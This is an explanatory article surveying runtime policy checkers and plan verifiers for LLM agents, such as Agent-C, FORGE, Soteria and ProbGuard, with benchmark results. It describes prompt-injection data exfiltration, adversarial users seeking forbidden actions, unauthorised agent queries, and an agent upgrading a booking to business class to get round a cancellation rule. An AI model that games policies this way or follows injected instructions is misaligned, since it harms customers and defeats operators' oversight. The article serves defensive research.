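In one retail task, Qwen3-8B first tried to open the customer's order. Agent-C rejected the call. In the next round, the model verified the customer by name and postcode, then completed the exchange.

Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal all the token probabilities. For these models, Agent-C waits for the whole output, checks the call and, if the call fails, sends the whole prompt again. This version and the one with token-level control both let through only calls that Z3 accepts, so they give the same guarantee. Kamath and colleagues ran both on Qwen3-8B. Without token-level control, the share of retail tasks completed within the rules fell from 42.1% to 36.5%, and the share of airline tasks from 39.3% to 36.7%. On the airline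 tasks, the model also processed 68% more input and wrote more than twice as much output.

### Conformance and utility

Kamath and colleagues define conformance as the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policies. Utility is the share in which it followed the policies and also passed τ-bench's own test of task completion, so it is close to the safe success rate. The table gives the results for closed models on τ-bench's ordinary tasks, from the December 2025 preprint.

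| Agent and domain | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

Versions of the Agent-C paper give different summary figures for utility. The preprint's abstract reports a rise from 71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. In the abstract for the 2026 ICLR conference, Kamath and colleagues report a rise from 66.1% to 69.3% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. The ICLR figures are better to use because they match the average of the preprint's tables over all 165 tasks. By these figures, Agent-C raised utility by about three percentage points for each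 model.

The overall conformance scores without Agent-C (77.4% for Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5) include 34 adversarial tasks, in which the user tries to obtain something the policy forbids. On the ordinary tasks, both models conformed about 86% of the time. The adversarial retail tasks account for much of the difference between the models' overall scores. Sonnet 4.5 conformed in only 23.5% of them and carried out the harmful request in 29.4%, compared with 70.6% and 3.9% for GPT-5. With Agent-C, neither model carried out any harmful request. But each domain had only 17 adversarial tasks, so a single task changes a score by almost six points.

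On open-weight models, Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, a smaller language model that reads the policy in English and judges whether the agent is following it. These are the results for Qwen3-32B on the ordinary tasks:

| Checker | Retail conformance | Retail utility | Airline conformance | Airline utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
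| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

DynaGuard missed violations and also blocked too much. In Sofia Li's case it let the agent open the order without verifying her, and in another retail task it rejected so many calls that the agent failed. AgentSpec did much better, and its utility on airline tasks was slightly higher than Agent-C's. With the smaller models Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, Agent-C had the highest utility on both retail and airline tasks.

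Part of the large gain in retail utility comes from how utility is defined. A task scores zero if the agent breaks a rule, even if the customer gets the right result. Without a checker, Qwen3-32B followed the rules in only 37.7% of retail tasks, so its utility couldn't have been higher than that. The results don't show how many of the additional successes were tasks that the agent would have completed without the checker, but by breaking a rule.

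In one adversarial task, an agent under AgentSpec verified a customer and then opened someone else's order. Agent-C blocked the same step because its rule compares the customer with the order's owner. But Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves. A developer could presumably write an AgentSpec predicate that looks up the owner, so another author's rules might have scored higher.

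Agent-C also took longer. Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds per ordinary task with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec and 333 with no checker.

### What a conformance score of 100% means

Kamath and colleagues scored conformance by analysing each completed trace against "the policies specified". They don't describe any scoring rules separate from the ones Agent-C enforces, so the same rules probably served both purposes. If so, Agent-C could hardly have scored below 100%, because it runs a call only if the rules permit it. The score is good evidence that the software works as designed, but not that the rules match the written policy, since any clause omitted from the rules would be missing from the scoring too.

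An agent can also conform by doing very little, since one that refused every request would never break a "before" rule. With Agent-C, Sonnet 4.5 conformed in every ordinary airline task but completed only 43.5% of them.

The other measures are more independent. τ-bench's own test checks whether the agent completed the task, and the authors listed the harmful calls for each adversarial task. The absence of those calls is therefore stronger evidence of safety than the conformance score, although the same authors wrote both the lists and the rules.

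Other studies state more clearly what they measure. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a checker with rules in the proof language Lean, defines compliance by the checker's own verdicts and reports task completion separately. Two of its 45 rules are stricter than the benchmark's policy, so an agent could follow the policy and still break a LEANGUARD rule. The study separately counts the calls that these two rules stop.

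Besides their own rules, Zhang and colleagues used an outside standard: a change to the airline database was wrongful if it didn't appear in the benchmark's reference solution. They also ran all 49 changes from the reference solutions through the gate in the correct order, and it blocked none of them. This tests for false blocks, which a conformance score can't detect.

### Solver checks on facts from the conversation

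*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) also uses Z3 to check each proposed call, but a language model supplies the facts. For each tool, an expert lists the variables the policy depends on, such as the time of booking or whether the agent has obtained some required information. GPT-4o fills in their values from the conversation and the call's arguments. Earlier steps affect the verdict only through these values.

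Z3 allows the call if some values of the remaining variables would satisfy the policy, so gaps in the rules tend to let calls through. An early version of the rules allowed cancellation of bookings made within the previous 24 hours but didn't forbid cancellation of older ones. This rule implies nothing about a booking made three days ago, so Z3 could allow its cancellation. Winston and colleagues found such gaps partly by running the benchmark, and repaired them by hand.

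When Z3 finds a conflict, the agent receives a minimal set of the conflicting conditions and can try again up to three times before control returns to the user. Winston and colleagues tested this with a GPT-4.1 agent on τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks, running each task four times. The checker reduced the share of invalid calls among those that changed data from about half to 29%. The agent also made fewer correct changes, and its success rate rose only slightly, but it became more consistent. With the checker, its chance of succeeding in all four runs was 26% lower than its chance of succeeding in one, compared with 40% lower without the checker.

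The remaining 29% is hard to compare with Agent-C's perfect conformance because the two studies seem to measure errors differently. Winston and colleagues appear to have compared the agent's changes with those the benchmark expects, so moving a passenger to the wrong flight would count as invalid even if the policy allowed it. GPT-4o may also have caused some errors by misreading the conversation or accepting a customer's false claim about the booking time. The study doesn't report how much each cause contributed.

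### Rules about what influenced an action

Whether an action is harmful sometimes depends on which earlier events influenced it. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document and email the summary. The document contains a hidden instruction to send out internal data, so the agent reads a confidential file and then writes an email to an outside address. Reading either document or sending an email is normally fine on its own.

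FORGE, the checker that Palumbo and colleagues built, records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event that it may have influenced. Its rules are in Datalog, a language for database queries. In the lines below, ":-" means "if":

```
Tainted(x) :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
Deny(x) :- ExternalSend(x), Tainted(x), HasSecret(x).
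```

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on such input, directly or through other events. Similar rules track secrets. FORGE blocks an email to an outsider if the email is tainted and carries a secret. In five test runs with a GPT-4.1-mini agent, a prompt that warned against leaking data failed to stop the leak every time. With the rules, no leak occurred, and the agent still completed all five harmless versions of the task.

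The graph is especially useful when several agents work at once, because an event may come earlier in the log without having influenced a given action. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on MALADE, a system of five agents that look for links between drugs and health outcomes. An agent must get a supervisor's approval before querying US drug labels, and approval for one agent session doesn't carry over to another. GPT-4.1 agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it. They answered correctly in every run, with or without FORGE. With FORGE, the average run took 67 seconds instead of 59, because blocked agents had to request approval and try again.

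On τ²-bench, the results depended on the model and the domain. Airline success rose from 63.0% to 77.5% for GPT-5.2 and from 78.5% to 86.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, but fell from 82.5% to 81.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The three-model airline average rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. In retail, where the tools already enforce many of the rules, the average rose only from 86.3% to 87.4%.

As with Reddy and colleagues' gates, the airline gain came from the tasks in which the checker intervened. FORGE blocked at least one action in 33 of the 150 combinations of model and task, and success in those 33 rose by 31.1 points, which accounts for the whole average gain (33/150 × 31.1 = 6.8 points). Some of the airline rules rely on what the customer says, such as the stated reason for cancelling, so they don't protect against false claims as well as a database lookup would.

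The cost was much higher on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the results of an agent's tools. Palumbo and colleagues used a GPT-4o agent with a standard defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of results. They then added either of two sets of FORGE rules:

| Protection | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% |
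| With rules on the source of each action | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| With a ban on consequential actions after untrusted input | 0.6% | 33.2% |

FORGE cautiously assumes that everything in the model's prompt may have influenced its output, because the software can't determine which parts the model used. After the agent reads one untrusted document, all its later actions therefore count as tainted, and a blanket ban on tainted actions stops much legitimate work. The rules in the middle row instead test whether the user asked for the action and where details such as the recipient came from. They block fewer legitimate actions than the ban and are almost as secure.

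FORGE's median decision on τ²-bench took less than a millisecond. Its guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through it and the recorded facts are accurate. For example, if an agent's code opens its own network connection, FORGE can't block what the code sends.

### Permitted steps that lead to a dead end

A monitor can establish that the agent has broken no rule so far, but not that a safe way to finish the task remains. Suppose a shop allows only one change to each order, and a customer wants to replace two items. The agent could replace both in one call. If it proposes to replace only the first, the monitor allows the call because no rule forbids it. When the agent then proposes to replace the second, the monitor correctly rejects the call, and the agent has no permitted way to complete the request.

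Agent-C looks ahead to some extent, since Z3 has to find a continuation that satisfies the rules. But the rules don't include the customer's goal, so stopping after the first replacement is an acceptable continuation. If a developer added the goal as a rule, it would conflict with the limit of one change, and Z3 would reject the first call.

It would still miss dead ends that depend on what the tools do. Suppose the first of two purchases uses up the customer's gift card. Z3 could treat the card as able to pay for the second too, because Agent-C's rules can't refer to the future contents of the database. Obligations have the same problem. Agent-C may let an agent open a file that the agent is expected to close later, but the closing tool may then fail. Kamath and colleagues' proof of compliance covers only sessions that end normally, so it wouldn't cover this one, which would end with an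 error and the file still open.

*Soteria* (2026) combines runtime enforcement with formally verified planning, so it checks a plan as well as individual calls. To work out whether a plan reaches its goal, a checker needs a description of what each action changes.

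## Planning models that work out an action's effects

A planning model lists each action's effects, so a checker can use it to compute the state that would follow a proposed action and reject the action if that state is forbidden, even if the action looks harmless. For example, few people would put turning on a microwave on a list of dangerous commands, because it is usually safe, but a checker that forbids running a microwave with metal in it can reject the command when there is a metal pot inside. It can also check a whole plan this way before the agent takes the first step.

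### Preconditions, effects and constraints

Developers usually write planning models in PDDL, which dates from 1998. A state in PDDL is a set of facts, such as "the pot is in the microwave". An action's preconditions are the conditions that must hold before it can run, and its effects are the facts that it adds or deletes. If the preconditions of action *a* hold in state *s*, the next state is:

s′ = (s − facts that *a* deletes) ∪ facts that *a* adds

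Facts that an action's effects don't mention stay the same, and any fact missing from the state counts as false. These conventions save the developer from listing everything an action leaves unchanged and every fact that is false. They can also hide hazards, because the checker treats a forgotten effect as no change and a forgotten fact as false.

The developer describes the actions once, in a domain file. Each task then has its own problem file, which lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. A later version of the language, PDDL3, also allows trajectory constraints, which are conditions on the whole sequence of states that a plan passes through. An `always` constraint must hold in every state, and a `sometime` constraint in at least one. A `sometime-before` constraint requires one condition to hold before another does. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SLoSa*, give the example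 of a worker who must tighten one nut before another:

```
(sometime-before (tightened nut2) (tightened nut1))
```

A plan that tightens nut2 first can still reach the goal of two tight nuts, but it violates the constraint.

A validator, such as the widely used program VAL, tests a finished plan against these files. The verifier that Xu and colleagues use stops at the first failure it finds, in this order:

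1. The plan must be readable and use only known actions and objects.
2. Each action's preconditions must hold when its turn comes.
3. The resulting states must satisfy the constraints.
4. The final state must satisfy the goal.

A plan that fails on a precondition is never judged safe or unsafe, so a planner can score few safety violations simply because most of its plans fail before that judgment.

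### A metal pot in a microwave

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, work through a seven-step plan in which a household robot heats a metal pot. They use a different logic, but the example also works in PDDL. Suppose the robot is already holding the pot in front of an open microwave. The last action and the safety constraint might look like this:

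```
(:action turn-on
  :parameters (?m - microwave)
  :precondition (not (open ?m))
  :effect (on ?m))

(:constraints
  (always (forall (?x - item ?m - microwave)
    (not (and (on ?m) (in ?x ?m) (metal ?x))))))
```

The constraint forbids any state in which a running microwave contains a metal item. The validator applies the three remaining actions in turn:

| Action | Preconditions | State afterwards | Constraint |
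|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | None | Robot holds pot, door open, microwave off | Satisfied |
| Put pot in microwave | Robot holds pot, door open | Pot in microwave, door open, microwave off | Satisfied |
| Close door | Door open | Pot in microwave, door closed, microwave off | Satisfied |
| Turn on microwave | Door closed | Pot in microwave, door closed, microwave on | Violated |

All the preconditions hold, so the robot could carry out the plan. The plan fails the check only because its third action produces a forbidden state. The robot hasn't moved yet, so the language model can still write a different plan. In a similar case from Wu and colleagues, the new plan was to pour the soup into a glass bowl and heat that instead.

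The same constraint covers any other action that starts the microwave, such as setting a timer, as long as the model lists "the microwave is on" among that action's effects.

### Who writes the plan

In the simplest arrangement, the language model writes a plan and a validator tests it. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues generalised this in 2024 as LLM-Modulo, a framework in which a set of external critics tests the plan. The language model revises the plan in response to their objections, and the critics test it again.

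The language model can instead translate the user's request into a PDDL problem and leave the planning to a conventional search program. LLM+P, which Bo Liu and colleagues described in 2023, did this with a domain file that a person had written. The search program found a plan that was correct for the problem as stated, and the language model translated it into ordinary language.

A search program never returns a plan that breaks the model's rules, but it may not return one in time. *SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested two such programs on 48 deliberately hard problems in each of two domains. Within five minutes per problem, OPTIC solved 46% in one domain and 65% in the other, and Fast Downward solved 27% and 15%. GPT-5.2 wrote valid plans for all the problems in under two minutes on average. Checking a plan is much easier than finding one, because a validator only has to step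 through one finished plan.

Search programs also need the goal and the actions to use the same vocabulary. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) tested tasks where the vocabularies differ, such as a goal of a "heated" object when the action is called "toast". Fast Downward solved 44% of such household tasks and none of the block-stacking ones. EvoPlan, in which a language model writes and repairs the plan, solved 98% to 100%. But a language model first translates the goal into the action model's terms, and if that translation is wrong, the validator will approve a plan for the wrong goal.

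An agent may not follow a plan that has already been verified, so a system can also check each action as the agent proposes it.

### Verifying a plan and then guarding each step

*Soteria*, from researchers at Princeton University and the data company Snowflake, describes a system of this kind for tool-using agents. Each tool has a contract with a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its result. Separate policy rules cover the order of calls and the flow of data between them. A language model drafts the contracts and rules, and people then check them against the written policy.

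For each request, the agent's language model writes a plan as a flowchart. An airline plan might look up a reservation, calculate the hours since booking, and then cancel or refuse depending on the result. Dafny, a program that proves properties of code, examines every path through the plan before the agent calls any tool. If the policy also requires checking that the passenger hasn't flown any part of the trip, Dafny finds a path that reaches the cancellation without this check. The plan fails, and the language model gets the error and up to eight chances to repair the plan.

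Nobody knows the booking time when Dafny examines the plan, so it can't compute a single next state as in the microwave example. It instead tracks a condition, Σ, that describes every state possible at each point in the plan, and uses it for three tests:

- **Contracts.** Σ and the condition for taking a branch must together imply the precondition of the tool on that branch.
- **Progress.** Σ must imply that at least one branch is open. Suppose the plan cancels bookings less than 24 hours old and refuses those more than 24 hours old. A booking exactly 24 hours old fits neither branch, so this test fails.
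- **Policy.** The calls along every complete path must satisfy all the rules, including rules about later steps, such as reading a file back after writing it.

The progress test catches some of the dead ends that Agent-C can miss. But a plan may legitimately end in a refusal, so passing the test doesn't mean the customer will get what they asked for.

During the task, the agent sees the remaining steps of the plan but may call other tools. A guard checks every call, planned or not, against the contracts and rules. If the language model runs out of attempts to repair a plan, the agent works from the best partly verified version, and the guard still applies. After each call, the guard compares the tool's result with the postcondition in its contract. If they disagree, the contract describes the tool wrongly and the plan's verification is unreliable too, so the system aborts the task.

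### How much Soteria improved the results

The developers tested Soteria on τ²-bench with four models, running each task once. The table gives the safe success rate.

| Agent | Airline, no checker | Airline, AgentSpec | Airline, Soteria | Retail, no checker | Retail, AgentSpec | Retail, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 20.2% | 19.3% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.0% | 36.0% | 62.0% | 34.2% | 32.5% | 45.6% |
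| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 26.0% | 70.0% | 31.6% | 29.8% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% | 46.5% | 37.7% | 90.4% |

With Soteria, no agent violated any rule. As with Agent-C, this was almost certain because the guard enforces the same rules that define a violation. The rules may also make the other agents look worse than they are. One rule requires a call to a particular tool that checks for flown flights, so an agent that correctly concluded from the flight dates that the passenger hadn't flown would still violate it.

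The largest gain, for Opus 4.6 on retail tasks, came mostly from helping the agent to act, which is valuable but isn't a gain in safety. Without a plan, the agent made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, and it often gathered the necessary facts and then transferred the customer to a person. With Soteria's plans, it always made a change when the task required one.

The agents without a checker were also unusually weak. Opus 4.6 completed 64.0% of airline tasks and 53.5% of retail tasks, including tasks completed with violations. Palumbo and colleagues reported 78.5% on airline tasks for the older Opus 4.5, and a retail average of 86.3% across three models. Soteria's developers set the models to low reasoning effort, which may explain much of the difference. An agent with more time to reason might gain less from a plan.

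The developers also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. With an unverified plan, GPT-5.4-mini had a safe success rate of 44%. Verifying the plan raised this to 46%, building it from reusable sub-plans raised it to 50%, and adding the guard raised it to 60%. The rates for Gemini 3 Flash were 32%, 32%, 38% and 62%. So checking the plan in advance contributed little by itself, and the guard contributed most. Adding the guard did not change Gemini's ordinary success rate of 62%, so the whole gain in safe success came from fewer violations in completed tasks.

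Soteria's advantage over simpler rules is also uncertain. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The developers allowed only three attempts to repair a plan in these runs, to save money. Soteria writes a new plan at every turn of a conversation, which raised the cost of an airline task from $0.32 to $0.80 with Opus 4.6, and from about $0.03 to $0.125 with GPT-5.4-mini.

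Results differed on 43 file and document tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks. A single plan covers each whole task, and Soteria reduced Opus 4.6's cost from $0.97 to $0.43. Safe success rose from 11.6% to 18.6%, but ordinary success fell from 30.2% to 18.6%. Many of the violations without Soteria were lapses in good practice, such as failing to read a file back after writing it, so some users might prefer the agent without Soteria, which finished more tasks.

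One of the developers' examples also shows a gap in the rules. An unguarded GPT-5.4-mini agent upgraded a booking to business class in order to cancel it. The benchmark gave full credit, though the Soteria paper calls this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. But Soteria's cancellation rules accept any booking whose record shows business class. If the agent upgraded the booking, read the record again and confirmed that the passenger hadn't flown, the guard would apparently allow the cancellation.

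### A logic-based checker for household robots

Wu and colleagues built their checker, VIRF, on an ontology, a formal description of kinds of things and how they relate. Its rules define classes of unsafe situation, such as a running microwave with metal inside. VIRF applies each action's effects to a copy of the scene, and a program called a reasoner then works out what follows. The reasoner can infer that a particular pot is metal from a general rule that pots are metal, so the scene description doesn't have to include that fact. Each step takes one to two seconds to check, and VIRF checks the steps of a plan in parallel.

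Wu and colleagues chose an ontology over PDDL because PDDL treats missing facts as false, while an ontology leaves them unknown, so VIRF can ask the user about them. Suppose the robot can't tell what a bowl is made of. PDDL treats "the bowl is metal" as false, so the plan passes the microwave constraint even if the bowl is metal. If the robot doesn't know whether the stove works, PDDL treats "the stove works" as false and blocks a plan that may be good.

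This advantage is real but smaller than Wu and colleagues suggest. VIRF treats the bowl as a possible hazard because one of its rules covers unknown materials in a running microwave. Its published procedure approves a plan whenever the reasoner can't derive an unsafe state, so a hazard that no rule covers still passes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that VIRF wouldn't identify putting a cat in a microwave as unsafe without a rule that implies it. A PDDL developer could also add a fact such as "material known" and make it a precondition for turning on the microwave.

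Wu and colleagues tested VIRF on 210 kitchen tasks from SafeAgentBench, with Gemini 2.5 writing the plans:

| Set-up | Plans with a hazardous action | Tasks completed | Safe tasks wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules or checker | 11.9% | 56.8% | 16.5% |
| Safety rules in the prompt | 0.9% | 70.5% | 21.4% |
| VIRF, rejection without explanation | 0.0% | 63.4% | 33.0% |
| VIRF, rejection with explanation | 0.0% | 77.3% | 20.2% |

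Putting the rules in the prompt removed most of the hazards, so the checker had few left to prevent. Explanations made a larger difference. When VIRF gave the language model the facts that made a plan unsafe, the model more often found a safe way to finish and gave up on fewer safe tasks.

VIRF can still miss hazards despite its score of 0%. With a weaker model, Qwen-72B, 1.3% of plans still contained a hazardous action. VIRF with Gemini also failed to reject 12.1% of the tasks labelled as inherently unsafe, although in some of these the agent may have found a safe way to do what the user wanted. The team behind VIRF had also corrected the benchmark's safety labels, for instance by marking it unsafe to microwave a whole potato, so the same people influenced both the rules and the test.

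### Constraints on space and time

A PDDL plan may include "go to the kitchen" without specifying how close the robot may pass to a person on the way. EvoPlan, by Nukapotula and colleagues, adds a second check for this. After VAL confirms that the plan is valid, navigation software turns each movement into a series of points on a map. EvoPlan tests these points against constraints in signal temporal logic, which sets rules for how measurements such as speed and distance may change over time. If a movement fails the test, the robot doesn't carry it out, and the language model plans again from the robot's current position.

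One constraint requires the robot to stay at least 0.48 metres from the nearest obstacle at all times. The checker can compute by how much a path satisfies it:

margin = smallest distance along the path − 0.48 m

A path with distances of 1.10, 0.70 and 0.53 metres has a margin of 0.05 metres and passes. If the last distance were 0.40 metres, the margin would be −0.08 metres and the path would fail.

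EvoPlan learns these limits from recordings of people driving cars or steering robots. The recordings contain only acceptable behaviour, so Nukapotula and colleagues created bad examples by altering them to include violations such as speeding or tailgating. The resulting constraints describe how those people normally moved, which may not be safe in every situation.

The same constraints can correct a driving system that plans without PDDL. EvoPlan predicts the next five steps for each possible action. If the chosen action would break a constraint while a pedestrian or vehicle is close, EvoPlan replaces it with the action that has the largest margin. On the driving benchmark Bench2Drive, this reduced a Qwen2.5-VL-based system's collisions from 14 to 4 and its total infractions from 20 to 7. When every available action breaks a constraint, EvoPlan can only select the least bad one.

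### Training on the verifier's verdicts

A developer can also use a verifier to train the language model that writes the plans. Fan and colleagues first trained models on verified plans, then used reinforcement learning with rewards based on VAL's results. Successful plans received the highest reward and unreadable plans the lowest. After training, Qwen3-14B wrote successful plans for 95.5% of test problems across four domains, up from about 1%, and violated a safety constraint in 0.5%. When the same problems were written in ordinary language instead of PDDL, success fell to 84.0% and safety violations rose to 4.0%.

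Training therefore makes unsafe plans rarer but doesn't guarantee safe plans at run time unless the verifier stays in place. When Fan and colleagues kept a verifier and let the trained model revise rejected plans, its success rate rose to 97.5%, with an average of 1.16 tries per problem. The untrained model reached only 25.0% with the same verifier, so training and verification work well together.

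Xu and colleagues applied a similar method to models small enough to run on a robot's own computer. Their trained Qwen3-4B succeeded on 70.5% of problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without special training, succeeded on 26.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol violated a safety constraint in only 0.5% of its plans, but 73.0% had already failed because a precondition was not met. The test required the models to answer without reasoning first, so it probably understates what GPT-5.6 Sol can do.

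### When the model leaves something out

A validator can guarantee only that a plan meets its constraints according to the planning model and the state it receives. Suppose the robot heats soup in a ceramic bowl with a metal spoon in it. If the model's "put in microwave" action moves only the bowl, the computed state won't show the spoon in the microwave. The validator will then approve the plan and the microwave will spark, even though the constraint against metal is correct and the validator works as designed.

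Soteria can detect some errors of this kind by comparing each tool's result with that tool's postcondition. But it detects them only after the tool has run, and only if the contract includes the relevant fact, in this case one about the spoon.

A misperceived object has the same consequence. If the camera system reports a steel bowl as glass, the validator has no basis for flagging a problem. Wu and colleagues tested VIRF's reasoning on scene descriptions corrected by hand. On 30 test scenes, their camera system was 76.3% accurate and took almost three minutes per scene. They also inserted errors into the descriptions, such as an object that was both plastic and metal, and VIRF stopped to ask every time. A reasoner can easily detect a contradiction like this, but there is none to detect when the camera system consistently reports a steel bowl as glass.

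Even with an accurate description of the scene, the robot may fail to produce the effects the model predicts. Xu and colleagues had a desktop robot arm stack blocks according to plans from two versions of their trained model. The verifier accepted 36 of the 60 plans, and the arm failed to complete nine of those, either because it placed a block too imprecisely and the stack failed or because the stack was beyond its reach.

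## Learned simulators that predict consequences

A learned simulator, which researchers usually call a world model, predicts an action's consequences from recorded runs or a language model's general knowledge. It might therefore predict that a spoon left in the soup will spark in the microwave, even if nobody listed that effect. A planning model contains only the effects a developer wrote into it. But a learned simulator can also get a simple effect wrong, which a correctly written planning model wouldn't.

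### Harm that appears several steps later

Prediction is most useful when an action breaks no rule now but causes harm later. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent setting up a Python project on someone's computer. To get the code running, the agent may change the version of Python that the operating system uses. The project then works, but the package manager and other services that relied on the old version break, and the owner may have to reinstall the system.

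An action's harm can also depend on an earlier task. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has set up a graphics tool that works with version R580 of a graphics-card driver. Later, the agent proposes installing version R590 to train a model. Updating a driver is routine, but this update would break the graphics tool. A rule against it would have to name the tool and the driver versions, and few developers would think of that in advance.

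To catch such cases, a checker needs a way to predict what will happen and a rule for deciding when the predicted outcome is bad enough to justify intervening.

### A Markov chain built from recorded runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025; earlier called *Pro2Guard*) forecasts by counting what happened in past runs. It uses a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. An expert chooses a few predicates, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each possible combination of true and false values is one state, and the expert marks some states as unsafe. Software then converts recorded runs into sequences of these states and counts the transitions.

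The paper's example is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for ten minutes or more while the stove is on. The following version uses invented numbers and four states:

- **Off:** the agent has turned the stove off, which ends the run safely.
- **Kitchen:** the stove is on and the agent is in the kitchen.
- **Away:** the stove is on and the agent has been away for less than ten minutes.
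- **Unsafe:** the stove is on and the agent has been away for ten minutes or more.

Suppose the developers record 59 runs, each starting when the agent turns on the stove.

| Transition | Times observed | Count plus one | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen to Off | 56 | 57 | 57/76 = 75% |
| Kitchen to Away | 18 | 19 | 19/76 = 25% |
| Away to Kitchen | 15 | 16 | 16/20 = 80% |
| Away to Unsafe | 3 | 4 | 4/20 = 20% |

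Adding one to each count prevents the chain from treating a possible transition as impossible just because it never occurred in the recordings.

Let *k* be the probability of eventually reaching Unsafe from Kitchen, and *a* the probability of reaching it from Away. An agent in the kitchen can reach Unsafe only by going away first. An agent that is away either returns to the kitchen or goes straight to Unsafe. So:

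k = 0.25a

a = 0.8k + 0.2

Substituting the first equation into the second gives a = 0.2a + 0.2, so a = 0.25 and k = 0.0625. The probability of staying safe is therefore 93.75% in the kitchen and 75% away from it.

ProbGuard intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold, θ. If θ is 0.9, it intervenes only once the agent leaves the kitchen. If θ is 0.7, it doesn't intervene even then, although the probability of a violation under the chain is 0.25 once the agent has left.

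This method scores the state the agent is already in, so the warning comes after the agent has left the kitchen. To warn before the agent leaves, the checker would also need a way to predict the next state, such as a planning model. The chain also ignores differences within a state, so an agent that has been away for nine minutes gets the same score as one that has just left. The developers could divide Away into shorter periods, but would then need more recordings to estimate the additional probabilities.

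### Household and driving tests

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard with a GPT-4o-mini agent on household tasks from SafeAgentBench. They built the chain from 30 recorded runs per task. When ProbGuard detected a risk, it either stopped the task or added a warning to the agent's prompt.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
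| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The warnings reduced unsafe runs by 65%, one of the paper's main results, but they also reduced completed tasks by about 12 percentage points. Without a checker, the violation and completion rates add up to 100%, so the study apparently counted a task as completed only if the agent did it without a violation. If so, ProbGuard lowered the safe success rate in every setting. The strictest setting prevented nearly all violations, but 87% of its runs ended with neither a violation nor a completed task.

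Wang, Poskitt and colleagues didn't report how AgentSpec's violation rate compared on these tasks. But they found that ProbGuard used 12% fewer tokens than AgentSpec, because stopping a risky run early avoids further calls to the language model. Looking up a stored probability took less than 50 milliseconds.

ProbGuard was also tested on Apollo, self-driving software that doesn't use a language model. In seven scenarios, the car eventually broke a traffic law or had a collision, and ProbGuard gave a warning beforehand every time. The warning times below are for these scenarios, and the last column comes from separate safe runs.

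| Threshold | Shortest warning | Median warning | Longest warning | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 6.22 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 9.33 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 15.84 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

ProbGuard's abstract reports warnings up to 38.66 seconds before a violation, but at that threshold it also flagged every safe run, so a driver could not use a warning to tell unsafe runs from safe ones. At the threshold that produced no false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. One of these came only 0.01 seconds before, which is shorter than the roughly 0.1 seconds a check takes.

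Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also calculated how many recordings would guarantee, with 95% confidence, that an estimated probability was within ten percentage points of the true one. The household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 recordings. The driving scenarios would need between 185 and 1,016 even for a weaker version of the guarantee. The tested chains had only 30 recordings each, so they had no such guarantee. Even with enough recordings, the guarantee would hold only if the chosen predicates captured everything about the past that affects future risk. Dantas and colleagues, who cite the 65% reduction in their survey, add that runtime monitoring guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

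### Choosing a threshold

A threshold implies a judgment about the relative cost of harm and false blocks. Suppose harm costs *L*, a false block costs *C*, and the probability of harm is *p*. If blocking always prevents the harm, blocking is better when:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

This is equivalent to blocking when the probability of staying safe, 1 − p, is below L / (L + C). A threshold of 0.9 makes sense if harm is nine times as bad as a false block. For an action that could delete a company's records, the ratio might be 1,000 to 1, which would put the threshold at about 0.999.

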